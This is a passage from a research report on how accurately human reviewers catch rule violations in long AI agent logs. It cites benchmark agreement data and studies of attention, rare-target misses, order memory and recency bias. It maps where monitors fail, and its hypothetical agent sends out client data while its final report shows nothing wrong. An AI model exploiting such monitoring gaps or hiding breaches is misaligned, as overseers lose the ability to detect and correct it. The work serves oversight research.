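Krippendorff's α (alpha) corrects for chance agreement much as κ does and works with more than two annotators. Shang and colleagues cite a common rule that values below 0.667 are too low even for tentative conclusions, and they use the risk-recognition labels mainly as a diagnostic. They deliberately included cases on which AI judges had disagreed, so agreement on typical cases may be higher. Still, annotators disagreed roughly one time in nine about whether a single action was safe, even though they did not have to find that action in a long log.

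### Finding the decisive step

The most detailed figures for long runs come from *LongRCA Bench*, where the runs averaged 156 steps. Zhang and colleagues employed students, who typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each run. The students had to name the role responsible for the failure, such as the planner or the part of the system that booked hotels, and find the root-cause step. This was defined as the earliest step to introduce an error that mattered to the failure and that the system never repaired.

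Most runs in the main round had only one usable label, but 294 had two or three, which gave 310 pairs of labels to compare. The two students named the same role in 66.1% of the pairs and chose exactly the same step in 40.3%.

| Pairs compared | Number | Same step | Within five steps | More than 20 steps apart | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the main round | 310 | 40.3% | 50.3% | 38.1% | 5 steps |
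| Pairs that named the same role | 205 | 59.0% | 67.3% | 24.4% | 0 steps |
| Pairs that named different roles | 105 | 3.8% | 17.1% | 64.8% | 42 steps |
| Practice round | 296 | 24.7% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 17.5 steps |

In the main round, only about one in six of the disagreeing pairs chose log entries within five steps of each other. Large gaps were much more common, especially when the students blamed different roles. This suggests that the students often understood the failure differently, rather than pointing to neighbouring entries for the same problem.

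One of the travel-planning runs shows why the task is difficult. The user wanted a three-day trip for $1,200. At steps 73 to 77, the hotel-booking agent recorded five hotels and treated the price per night as the price for both nights. Other parts of the system later checked the plan and corrected a separate arithmetic error, but the hotel price stayed wrong to the end of the 223-step run. With the correct price, flights and lodging alone would have cost $1,230.

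The reference label for this run is step 73, the first of the five records, although the agent later chose the hotel it recorded at step 74. A student who picked step 74 would have understood the failure but still counted as disagreeing on the exact step.

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) set a similar task in *TRAJDEBUG* and had three people label each failed run. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 91.2% of the time on 400 customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 66.7% of the time on coding runs, which averaged about 120 steps. Length may explain part of the difference, but annotators also had to understand software to label the coding runs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

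The coding figure also leaves out the most disputed runs. Annotators labelled 110 runs, but the researchers dropped the 24 in which all three annotators chose different steps. With those runs included, pairs of annotators agreed about 52% of the time. The published figure implies that all three annotators agreed on about 43 of the 86 remaining runs and exactly two agreed on the rest, so agreement was unanimous on about 39% of all 110.

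In a smaller exercise, Qi and colleagues had three undergraduates judge 50 failed runs step by step. Even then, their agreement on whether a step contained an error was moderate (κ of 0.54, on a version of the measure for more than two annotators). They agreed less on whether the agent later repaired each error, whether the error persisted or whether it made no difference (κ of 0.38).

AI systems find the decisive step less often than people agree on it. Zhang and colleagues tested five existing methods on all 1,140 runs, using the same AI model for each. These methods found the exact reference step in 2.8% to 13.2% of runs. The team's own method found it in 24.1%, by first pulling suspicious passages out of the log and then checking whether each mistake was already present in an earlier instruction. With other AI models on a 200-run subset, the best result was 31.5%.

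These scores are based on the final reference labels, so they are not directly comparable with agreement between two students. For a closer comparison, Zhang and colleagues took the 294 runs with several labels, picked one student's answer at random for each run, and scored the methods against it. Their method matched the student's step 23.5% of the time on average, compared with 40.3% for pairs of students. The students had an advantage because they knew how the benchmark had scored the run, information the AI methods lacked.

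### What agreement says about accuracy

If each run has only one right answer, disagreements again limit the students' average accuracy, because at least one label in each differing pair must be wrong. In *LongRCA Bench*, 185 of the 310 pairs chose different steps, so at most 435 of the 620 labels (70%) can have been correct. If the students were equally accurate, made unrelated mistakes and rarely chose the same wrong step, their accuracy would have been about 63%, because both would then be right in about 40% of pairs (0.63 × 0.63), which is the share that agreed.

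By the same reasoning, average accuracy on the phone runs is at most about 94%. Neither calculation gives a minimum accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators does not estimate the accuracy of the final labels.

Annotators may make the same mistakes because they work from the same material. In *LongRCA Bench*, they all knew how the run had ended and had summaries of its activity written by an AI model. As a precaution, the researchers told the model to describe events without judging their cause, and required students to support their answers with evidence from the original log. The summaries could still influence where people looked. If a summary of the running example described step 14 as "searched for a supplier's address", two reviewers might both skip the preview and miss the client file.

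Qi and colleagues gave annotators more direct help by showing them the decisive step that each of three AI models proposed. On the coding runs, the final human label matched the models' proposals 55.8%, 48.8% and 31.4% of the time. The researchers point out that no single model consistently determined the answer, but annotators who chose among the proposals would also produce a spread like this. To find out how much the proposals raised agreement, a second group would have to label the same runs without seeing the proposals.

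Discarding disputed runs raises agreement further and makes the annotators look more accurate, although their judgments haven't changed. If each coding run has one correct step, the annotators' average accuracy could be at most 72% over all 110 runs and at most 83% over the 86 that remained. The effect is much smaller in *LPS-Bench*, where the researchers left out only six runs. The AI evaluator matched both annotators on 202 of the remaining 210 (96%), and it would have scored 94% if all six disputed runs had counted against it.

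It is reasonable to discard such runs from a test set, since a label that only one person in three supports is a poor standard for scoring anyone else. But agreement on the remaining runs should not be treated as agreement on all of them, and a company reviewing its own agents still has to decide what to do about a disputed run. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement better, by calculating it before experts resolved the disputes.

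### When both reviewers may be right

Reviewers can disagree without any of them being mistaken, because a failed run can have several defensible causes. In the exercise by Qi and colleagues, failed runs contained an average of 7.6 errors that all three annotators recognised. Agents later repaired about 62% of the errors other than the decisive one, but about 31% persisted to the end.

Annotators can also disagree about how to apply their definition of a decisive error. A step qualifies if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed, assuming everything afterwards went right. Several steps in the same run can pass that test, and annotators then have to choose the earliest. One annotator might count a vague plan near the start, while another thinks the agent could still have carried it out successfully and blames a later action.

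The *LongRCA Bench* results partly fit this explanation. Students who blamed different roles usually chose steps far apart, so they seem to have been giving different accounts of the failure more than trying to find the same event. Zhang and colleagues also mention MP-Bench, a benchmark that accepts several plausible steps as causes of the same failure. When a failure has several plausible causes, people who must choose one step will disagree even if they all read the log perfectly.

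Some of the disagreement was probably error, though. Students chose the same step in 24.7% of pairs in the practice round and 40.3% in the main round, although the definition of the root cause had not changed. The researchers used the practice round to improve how students navigated long logs and recorded evidence, which suggests some early disagreements came from trouble using the log. The two rounds covered different runs, so practice may not explain the whole increase. The published figures also do not show how many disagreements were mistakes.

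### Where order rules probably fit

None of these studies measured agreement on order rules over long runs, so any estimate must be inferred from their results. Agreement was roughly 88% to 99% on whether the agent finished its task, which is a yes-or-no question, like whether it followed an order rule. But the evidence for success is often easy to find at the end of the run. When Wang and colleagues gave four AI judges only the final screenshot, the judges were still correct about 81% to 86% of the time. Giving them 48 screenshots from the whole run improved accuracy by only 2.4 to 7 percentage points.

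The end of a run is much less useful for checking an order rule. In the running example, the final success report contains no sign of the breach. A reviewer has to find both the opening and the upload in the log, so the task is more like searching for the decisive error in *LongRCA Bench*.

Checking an order rule should still be easier than searching for a root cause. Whether a step opened a client file is usually a question of fact, while naming a root cause requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Two reviewers can also reach the same correct verdict from different evidence. If the agent had opened another client file at step 50, one reviewer could cite steps 14 and 71 and the other steps 50 and 71, and both would have found a violation. Agreement on runs that break an order rule therefore probably falls between the figures for whole-run success and those for exact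 root causes.

Agreement over all runs could look much better than that. Of the company's 1,000 runs, 50 contain a violation. If two reviewers each found half of the violations, with unrelated misses and no false alarms, each would miss 25 violations. But they would disagree on only about 25 runs and agree on about 97.5%, slightly more than the annotators in *LPS-Bench*.

The company would learn more from the roughly 37 runs that at least one reviewer had flagged. The reviewers would agree on only a third of them. Both reviewers would also have passed about 12 runs that broke the rule, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal them.

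## Noticing the events and remembering their order

A reviewer who understands the rule can still miss a violation. In the running example, the reviewer has to notice that the search preview at step 14 opened a client file, notice that the upload at step 71 sent something outside the company, and realise that the upload came second. A reviewer who misses any of these will pass a run that broke the rule.

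### Three links in a chain

Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of these three links, and success at one has no effect on the others. The reviewer would then have a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, chance of catching a violation, and would miss more than a quarter of them. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured the three links on agent logs.

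Repeated violations are easier to catch than a single one, but only if the reviewer noticed the event that made them violations. Suppose the agent opens the client file and then sends out three files. A reviewer who noticed the opening has a 0.81 chance of noticing each upload and placing it after the opening, so the chance that all three go undetected is 0.19³, which is less than 1%. But the reviewer has a 0.1 chance of overlooking the opening, and would then have no reason to object to any of the uploads. The overall chance of detection is therefore 0.9 × (1 − 0.19³), or about 0.89, and even a hundred uploads could not raise it above 0.9.

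| Chance of success at each link | Detection with one forbidden event | Detection with three forbidden events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The same calculation applies if the agent opens three client files and then makes a single upload. The reviewer has three chances to notice a trigger event but only one to notice the upload, so the upload becomes the limiting factor.

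Missing an event and misremembering the order of events affect judgments of compliant runs differently. If an agent emails a supplier at step 9, opens a client file at step 14 and sends nothing afterwards, a reviewer who doesn't notice the file being opened still correctly passes the run. A reviewer who notices both events but reverses their order raises a false alarm. With the same 90% chances of noticing each event and remembering their order, this would happen about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Inattention therefore mostly lowers sensitivity, while confusion about order also lowers specificity.

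Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A reviewer might read nine runs in ten with full attention and catch everything, but skim the tenth and catch nothing. Each link would still succeed 90% of the time, but the reviewer would catch 90% of violations instead of the 73% expected if errors were independent, and extra uploads would make no difference. Noticing the client file could also prompt a reader to watch for uploads, which would make the second link more likely to succeed when the first does. Multiplying the success rates of the three links gives a reasonable starting estimate, but it could be too high or too low.

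### Attention over a long session

Psychologists have studied lapses of attention in monotonous work since 1948, when Mackworth published the first major laboratory experiments on keeping watch. The longer people watched for brief signals, the less likely they were to detect them. Klein and Feltmate review the 75 years of research that followed in *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Much of that research was motivated by jobs such as radiology and air-traffic control.

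*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of the drop in the first 15 minutes, and that it starts earlier when the task is harder. Another review, *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

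Reviewers who take 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory, as in *Beyond Final Answers*, could finish one trajectory before most of such a decline occurred, but not three in a row. Someone who read the running example at an even pace over 30 minutes, closer to the speed of the students in *LongRCA Bench*, would reach the upload at step 71 after nearly 18 minutes.

In most vigilance experiments, the signals are brief, and a participant who misses one can't go back for it. A log reviewer, by contrast, chooses the pace and can reread a step. That freedom may slow the decline in vigilance, but it also lets a bored reviewer skim and miss steps.

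Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. A tired observer may become worse at telling signals from everything else, or may demand stronger evidence before reporting one. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out that the detection rate falls in both cases, and that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to show which has happened. In their editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its cause an open question.

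In log review, the two explanations would correspond to different mistakes at step 14. One reviewer reads the words in the preview without registering that they come from a client file, and a break might help with that. Another registers it but decides it is too minor to report, in which case a clear instruction to report every doubtful case might help.

### Rare violations

People also miss things more often when there is rarely anything to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more when targets appear in 10%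 of pictures or fewer.

Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of it in radiologists and US airport screeners, and in drivers, who notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare. Targets in screening jobs can be much rarer than in most experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

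People may miss rare events partly because their minds wander when nothing turns up. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), participants looked for a coloured T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the software asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. The final analysis covered 60 people.

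Participants missed more of the rare targets, and they were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between rare and common targets. The researchers did not control when people's minds wandered and relied on participants to report it, so the experiment does not firmly establish that mind wandering caused the misses. The results fit the idea that reviewers miss rare violations partly because they have stopped reading properly.

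Eye-tracking studies that Dewis and colleagues discuss found that people often miss a rare target because they never look directly at it. When they do look at it, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common target.

An order violation may not be rare in the same way as the targets in the search experiments. If 5% of the company's runs break the rule, a reviewer has about a one-in-three chance of reading 20 runs without seeing a violation, which is long enough to start expecting none. But the agent might open client files and email outsiders every day, in which case each event would be common and only the forbidden sequence would be rare. The experiments used single targets, so they do not show whether people would overlook familiar events that matter only in combination.

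The effect has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that increased detection of rare targets was mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. Two reviewers who work separately might still help, since the pairs in that experiment worked together on the same search.

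### Rare findings in long recordings

Reading a capsule endoscopy resembles log review more closely than searching for letters does. The patient swallows a small camera that takes many thousands of pictures on its way through the gut. A doctor looks through them for signs of disease, some of which appear in only a few pictures.

*Artificial intelligence that determines the clinical significance of capsule endoscopy images* compared eight readers on 20 recordings. Without assistance, the four experts found 34.3% of the lesions on average, and the four trainees found 24.7%. The experts took about 53 minutes per recording and the trainees about 81. Each expert found between 32% and 36% of the lesions, so comparing their totals would not have revealed that each was missing about two-thirds of them.

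When software flagged pictures as significant, the same experts found 73.0% of the lesions and the trainees 53.1%, in less time. This suggests that people had been overlooking visible lesions. Displays that draw attention to possible events may offer a similar benefit in log review.

Detection rates vary widely between studies. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) covered 249 examinations from six hospitals, and conventional reading found 1,339 of 1,550 lesions, or 86.4%. The readers took only about 18 minutes per recording, so longer reading times can't explain the better result. The two studies used different recordings and readers, and they may have defined lesions differently.

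In capsule examinations of the colon, readers miss some polyps because the camera didn't record them, just as an agent's log may fail to record a file transfer. *Low Colon Capsule Endoscopy (CCE) False Negative Rate for Polyps* attributes 20 of 26 missed polyps (77%) to reader error, so most of the missed polyps were apparently in the recording and the reader failed to report them.

A capsule reader can report each lesion independently, but a reviewer checking an order rule has to find two events. If a reviewer noticed each event 86.4% of the time, they would notice both in about 75% of runs. At 34.3%, they would notice both in only about 12%. These figures show how sharply performance falls when a verdict depends on noticing both events, but they are not estimates for agent logs, where events appear in words and may be much easier to recognise than a small patch of bleeding.

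### Checking an AI agent's work

The most relevant recent experiment on attention had people check code written by an AI agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Six took part only in a pilot and two had incomplete sessions, so the results cover the other 36, aged 19 to 35. Each participant used a coding agent to produce six short functions, in two rounds of three.

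In each round, the agent wrote three functions. One was correct, one had a seeded error that made the supplied tests fail, and one had a seeded error that the tests did not catch, which the researchers called a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the requirements whenever they liked. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

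In the first round, participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%). They then saw how their first three solutions had performed, and in the second round they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51%). The feedback may have made them more careful, though they also had more practice by then.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed after the feedback. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't.

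Participants also spent longer on the tasks they got right, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on the ones they got wrong. Part of that gap may be the time needed to repair a defect after finding it. The seven participants who described themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

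Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down, and the result looks much like the chain of links above.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task contained a silent defect | 71 | |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
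| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants succeeded nearly nine times in ten at each stage after the first, but they completed every stage in only 26 of the 71 tasks. They fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28.

The largest loss came from checks that were too general. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants did some checking beyond the test results in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks they did nothing more specific than rerun an example or ask the agent to check its work.

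A log reviewer can make the same mistake by reading every step carefully without asking where a client file might have been opened. Five participants had evidence of the defect on their screens but did not understand what it meant. Similarly, a reviewer might read the preview at step 14 and see only a search result.

Two of the silent defects concerned the order of events. In one, the code kept the first status reading for a machine even when a later one existed. In the other, it kept the first waiting-list request it found instead of the earliest one. Participants fixed the first defect in 4 of 12 cases and the second in 5 of 11. The combined rate of 39% matches the rate for all silent defects. Mistakes about the order of events were no harder to find than the others, but the numbers are small, and judging code that sorts events is different from judging a sequence of events.

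A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a function that failed its tests, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects, whether the defects came before or after a visible failure.

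The study concerns code rather than action logs, and some of the differences should favour log reviewers. A reviewer with an order rule knows which two kinds of event to look for, while these participants had to work out which requirement the agent had broken. But a log reviewer can't test a suspicion by running the code, as a programmer can. Silent defects also appeared in one task out of three, so participants had far more reason to expect defects than someone reviewing an agent that rarely breaks a rule has to expect violations.

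### Which event came first

Once a reviewer has noticed both events, their verdict depends on the order they remember, unless they check the log again. The tendency to give late events more weight in an overall evaluation is a separate problem, because it can distort a judgement even when the reviewer remembers the order correctly.

In *Event boundaries shape temporal organization of memory by resetting temporal context*, Pu, Kong and colleagues (2022) showed people sequences of 36 pictures of objects in coloured frames, about one every five seconds. In some sequences the frame colour stayed the same, and in others it changed after every six pictures, which divided the sequence into episodes. Immediately after each sequence, participants saw pairs of the pictures and chose the one that had appeared more recently.

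In the first experiment, 26 participants ordered two pictures from the same episode correctly about ten percentage points more often than two from neighbouring episodes, although the same number of pictures separated each pair. Order memory was better within an episode, and worse across a boundary, than in sequences with no colour changes.

Distance also affected accuracy. In the second experiment, 27 people saw sequences in which the colour changed every four pictures. For pairs on opposite sides of a boundary, accuracy was about ten points higher when three pictures came between the two than when only one did. Accuracy was higher still for pairs within an episode. With one picture in between, it was about 22 points higher than for equally close pairs across a boundary, and about 12 points higher than for pairs across a boundary with three pictures in between.

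Other researchers have found similar boundary effects, though not in every task. *Pupil-linked arousal signals track the temporal organization of events in memory* reports poorer order memory across boundaries in three experiments. Participants also remembered pairs that spanned a boundary as farther apart than equally spaced pairs from the same episode. In *Shared and distinct cognitive processes across multiple virtual navigation tasks* (2026), 24 people were about 15 points less accurate at ordering images from a film when a boundary separated the images. They showed no such effect in a task where sounds marked the boundaries, but their accuracy there was only a little better than guessing.

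An agent's log also has boundaries between subtasks. In the running example, the agent might finish looking for an address, start work on the spreadsheet, and later try to convert it. The long gap between steps 14 and 71 should make their order easier to remember, while the change of subtask should make it harder. The experiments used gaps of only a few pictures, so they can't show which effect would be stronger over 57 steps. They suggest that people may be most likely to confuse the order of two events that are close together on either side of a boundary, such as opening a client file at the end of one subtask and sending an email at the start of the next.

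Ordinary logs also contain clues about order that a series of unrelated pictures does not. If the agent uploads figures copied from a client file, a reviewer who remembers both the upload and the opening of the file can work out that the agent opened the file first. The reviewer can't do this when the events have no such connection, as with the email to a supplier at step 9.

### Reading with the record open

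A reviewer normally doesn't have to rely on memory, because the log is still available. A reviewer who writes down "client file, 14" and "upload, 71" can compare the numbers to see which event came first. If these notes make the order certain and the chance of noticing each event stays at 90%, detection rises from 73% to 81%. The remaining misses happen when the reviewer doesn't notice one of the events.

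The open record also lets a reviewer who missed an earlier event find it later. When the reviewer reaches the upload at step 71, they can search the previous 70 steps for a client file. But they have to suspect the upload before they look back, and a text search for "open file" would not find step 14 if the log recorded that step as a search.

People do not always use information they have access to. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants could consult the code and the requirements throughout, but they still left 43 of 71 silent defects in place. An experiment on order memory would be closer to log review if it compared people who could and could not scroll back, but no published study appears to have done this with long agent logs. The results of Pu and colleagues are therefore best read as a warning about verdicts given from memory, such as a quick "no, that was earlier" at the end of a long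 session.

### Several rules and many objects

A reviewer applying a single rule of the form "never X after Y" only has to remember whether Y, the trigger, has happened yet. The reviewer has more to remember when a company applies several rules at once. Five such rules can involve ten kinds of event, and the same step may be harmless under one rule, a trigger under another and a violation under a third.

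Radiologists face a comparable problem. Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, give the example of a doctor who overlooks a broken rib while looking for pneumonia. They created a laboratory version in which people searched for any of several targets at once, some specific and others defined more broadly.

Broad definitions seem to make events easier to miss. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* found that people were more likely to miss targets when they were looking for a category than when they were looking for a specific thing. The category "anything sent outside the company" covers emails, uploads, calendar invitations and perhaps a web search that contains a client's name. A reviewer who is picturing an email may not recognise that using a file converter can also count.

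Rules that apply to each client separately, such as the ban on sending out a client's data after opening that client's file, further multiply the facts a reviewer must remember. With 20 clients, three such rules create 60 facts. Most of these won't matter at any given step. But suppose the agent sends out a spreadsheet with rows from ten clients. If the reviewer has a 95% chance of remembering correctly whether the agent had already opened each client's file, the chance of being right about all ten is only about 60%.

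Under strain, a reviewer may stop tracking each client separately and check only whether the agent had opened any client file. The reviewer is then applying a stricter rule, which leads to false alarms. One of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* was the same mistake in code. The agent had to remove duplicate check-ins for each gym class, but its code kept a single list of members for all classes, so anyone who attended two classes was dropped from the second. Participants fixed this in only 3 of 12 tasks.

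### Watching for order violations in hospitals

Hospitals have long employed people to watch staff work and judge whether they follow rules about the order of events. *Hand hygiene compliance among healthcare workers* (2026) lists the World Health Organization's five moments for cleaning hands: before touching a patient, before a sterile procedure, after exposure to body fluids, after touching a patient and after touching the patient's surroundings. An observer on the ward records whether staff clean their hands at each of these moments.

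Hand-hygiene rules have the form "no X after Y until Z", in the terms used for agents. After touching one patient (Y), a nurse must not touch the next (X) until they have cleaned their hands (Z). The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2023) tells its auditors that a "before" moment should generally have a matching "after" moment, unless the auditor did not see it. In one of its examples, a cleaner mops up vomit beside a bed, cleans their hands, moves the patient's table, cleans their hands again and leaves. The auditor should record two correct moments, one for each contact.

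Hospitals recognise that an observer can follow only a few people at once. The audit guide of WRHA, the health authority for Winnipeg in Canada, allows experienced observers to watch up to three people at a time, and warns that the count of missed opportunities may be inaccurate when several people are working quickly. A log reviewer following three sub-agents has a similar task, but can stop and reread.

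The published figures provide little evidence of how accurate the observers are. Jeanes, Coen and colleagues (2015), in *Collecting the data but missing the point*, compared routine audits at a large English hospital with researchers' observations on three of its wards during the same period.

| Ward | Median compliance in routine audits | Median compliance in research observations |
|---|---|---|
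| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 43% |
| 3 | 100% | 40% |

The hospital's auditing practices could produce most of the gap even if every auditor had perfect attention and memory, so the gap does not show that the routine auditors overlooked half of the violations. Jeanes and colleagues interviewed 52 of the hospital's auditors, and 13 said that they repeated an audit until it produced a high score. Only 22 had received the formal training, and 35 had no time set aside for the work. Some wards had stopped counting opportunities that they considered low risk.

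Jeanes, Coen and colleagues (2018) later found similar weaknesses in hand hygiene research. In *Validity of hand hygiene compliance measurement by observation*, they reviewed 71 studies and judged none free of bias. Only 26 had tested whether observers agreed with one another, and 16 of those had done so only during training. The researchers also warn that rapid successive actions and long observation periods can lead to recording errors, but they give no error rate.

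Training can produce good agreement between observers. The six infection-control specialists in *Hand hygiene compliance among healthcare workers* reached a κ of 0.82 after they had trained together and observed 20 staff in a trial. But they could still all have missed the same quick contact between a hand and a bed rail. To measure how often observers miss such contacts, researchers would need an independent record, such as a video that others had checked frame by frame.

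## Recency and other effects of presentation order

A reviewer may notice both the client file and the upload, know which came first, and still pass the run because the rest of it looked fine. People can give too much weight to the last things they read (a recency effect) or to the first (a primacy effect). Psychologists have found both effects, mostly by asking people to weigh conflicting evidence. Checking a run against an order rule involves much less weighing, so only some of their findings apply.

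### The order of events and the order of reading

The agent in the running example would have obeyed the rule if it had uploaded the spreadsheet at step 14 and opened the client file at step 71. Reviewers therefore have to respond to the order in which the agent acted. But the order in which they read the steps shouldn't change their verdict. If the log viewer lists the newest steps of the original run first, the reviewer reads about the upload before the client file, but the verdict should stay the same because the agent's actions haven't changed.

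*Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000) notes that the order of evidence is often informative, but that it also affects people's final beliefs when it appears to be uninformative. People read the steps of most agent logs in the order they happened, so a wrong verdict on such a log doesn't show whether reading order played any part. Psychologists avoid this problem by using evidence that they can present in either order without changing its meaning.

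### A permanent violation and an average impression

Once X has followed Y, the run has permanently broken the rule. An overall impression gives that violation less weight. If a reviewer scored every acceptable step 1 and every unacceptable step 0, then took the average, the running example would score 119 out of 120, or 0.99. A 12-step run with the same single breach would score 0.92. The longer run looks safer only because the agent did more harmless work, although both runs broke the rule. Taking the lowest score instead of the average would correctly give both runs 0.

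Few reviewers would calculate such an average, but a general impression can dilute an early breach in much the same way.

### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of how impressions change with each new item is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, a person starts with some degree of belief in a claim, and each new piece of evidence moves it up or down. The model has one mode for estimating a quantity, which works like a moving average, and another for evaluating a single claim, such as "this run was safe". Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), write the update as:

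C(k) = C(k−1) + w(k) × (s(k) − R)

- C(k) is the degree of belief after item k, from 0 to 1.
- s(k) is the strength of item k, from −1 (strongly against the claim) to +1 (strongly for it).
- R is a reference point, which is 0 in evaluation mode.
- w(k) is the weight of the adjustment. It equals α × C(k−1) for negative evidence and β × (1 − C(k−1)) for positive evidence, where α and β are the person's sensitivity to each kind.

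With these weights, bad news lowers a high belief more than a low one, and good news raises a low belief more than a high one. Suppose a reviewer whose sensitivities are both 1 starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees one bad item (−0.6) and one good item (+0.6).

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, then good | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |
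| Good, then bad | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |

Depending on their order, the same two items leave the reviewer either fairly confident or fairly doubtful that the run was safe. With both sensitivities at 1, the gap between the two results equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the reviewer initially believed. The order effect therefore grows with the strength of the conflicting evidence.

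*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors and predicts that order should not affect their judgments when all the evidence points the same way. Evidence for this prediction is mixed. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) confirmed that recency was stronger when two conflicting items were further apart in value. But they also found that this distance was the main influence on recency even when both items pointed the same way, which the model does not predict.

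The formula also applies to the whole running example. Suppose each ordinary step has an invented strength of +0.05 and the upload has one of −0.9, again starting from 0.5 with both sensitivities at 1. The reviewer's belief that the run is safe rises to 0.99 by step 70, and the upload at step 71 cuts it to 0.10. After twelve more ordinary steps it is back above 0.5, and by step 120 it reaches 0.93. If the upload had been the last step, the reviewer would have finished at 0.10.

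Making the breach look worse barely lowers the final belief. An upload with a strength of −1 would reduce the belief to zero, but the belief would still recover to 0.92 by the end. The formula lets the belief recover from any breach as long as the reviewer keeps responding to good steps.

### What the model predicts for long logs

Hogarth and Einhorn expected the direction of the order effect to depend on the task. They called a task simple if each piece of evidence was a single item of a familiar kind, and complex if it involved a lot of information or unfamiliar material. They treated a series of about 17 items or more as long. For mixed evidence, the predictions are:

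| Series | Step-by-step judgement | End-of-sequence judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | A push towards primacy | A push towards primacy |

The explanation for complex tasks is that people can't hold all the evidence in mind until the end, so they update as they go, even if nobody asks them to, and show recency in both formats. People also become less sensitive to each new item as a long series goes on. This declining sensitivity would slow the recovery in the invented example, where sensitivity stayed at 1.

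An agent log is long and complex, so the model predicts that early steps will have more influence (primacy). But in experiments where people read forty announcements about a company, half of them good and half bad, and then valued its shares, the later announcements had more influence (recency). Primacy and recency can also occur together. *Imprecise counting of observations in averaging tasks predicts primacy and recency effects* examines both in people who average a sequence of numbers.

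In the running example, it may not matter much whether a reviewer gives extra weight to the start or the end of the log. The breach at step 71 has 70 ordinary steps before it and 49 after it, so the extra weight would go mostly to harmless steps either way.

### Judging along the way or at the end

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, directly compared the two formats. Participants read a summary of a criminal case, then four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Half read the prosecution's evidence first, and half read the defence's first. They rated the probability that the defendant was guilty and gave a verdict of guilty or not guilty.

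In the first study, 81 of the 159 participants judged the case after every piece of evidence. Their final ratings of guilt averaged 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Order also significantly affected their verdicts. The other 78 participants saw each side's four pieces together and judged only after each set. Qiao and Lagnado call this the end-of-sequence condition, although it included one judgement halfway through. Order did not significantly affect this group's ratings or verdicts.

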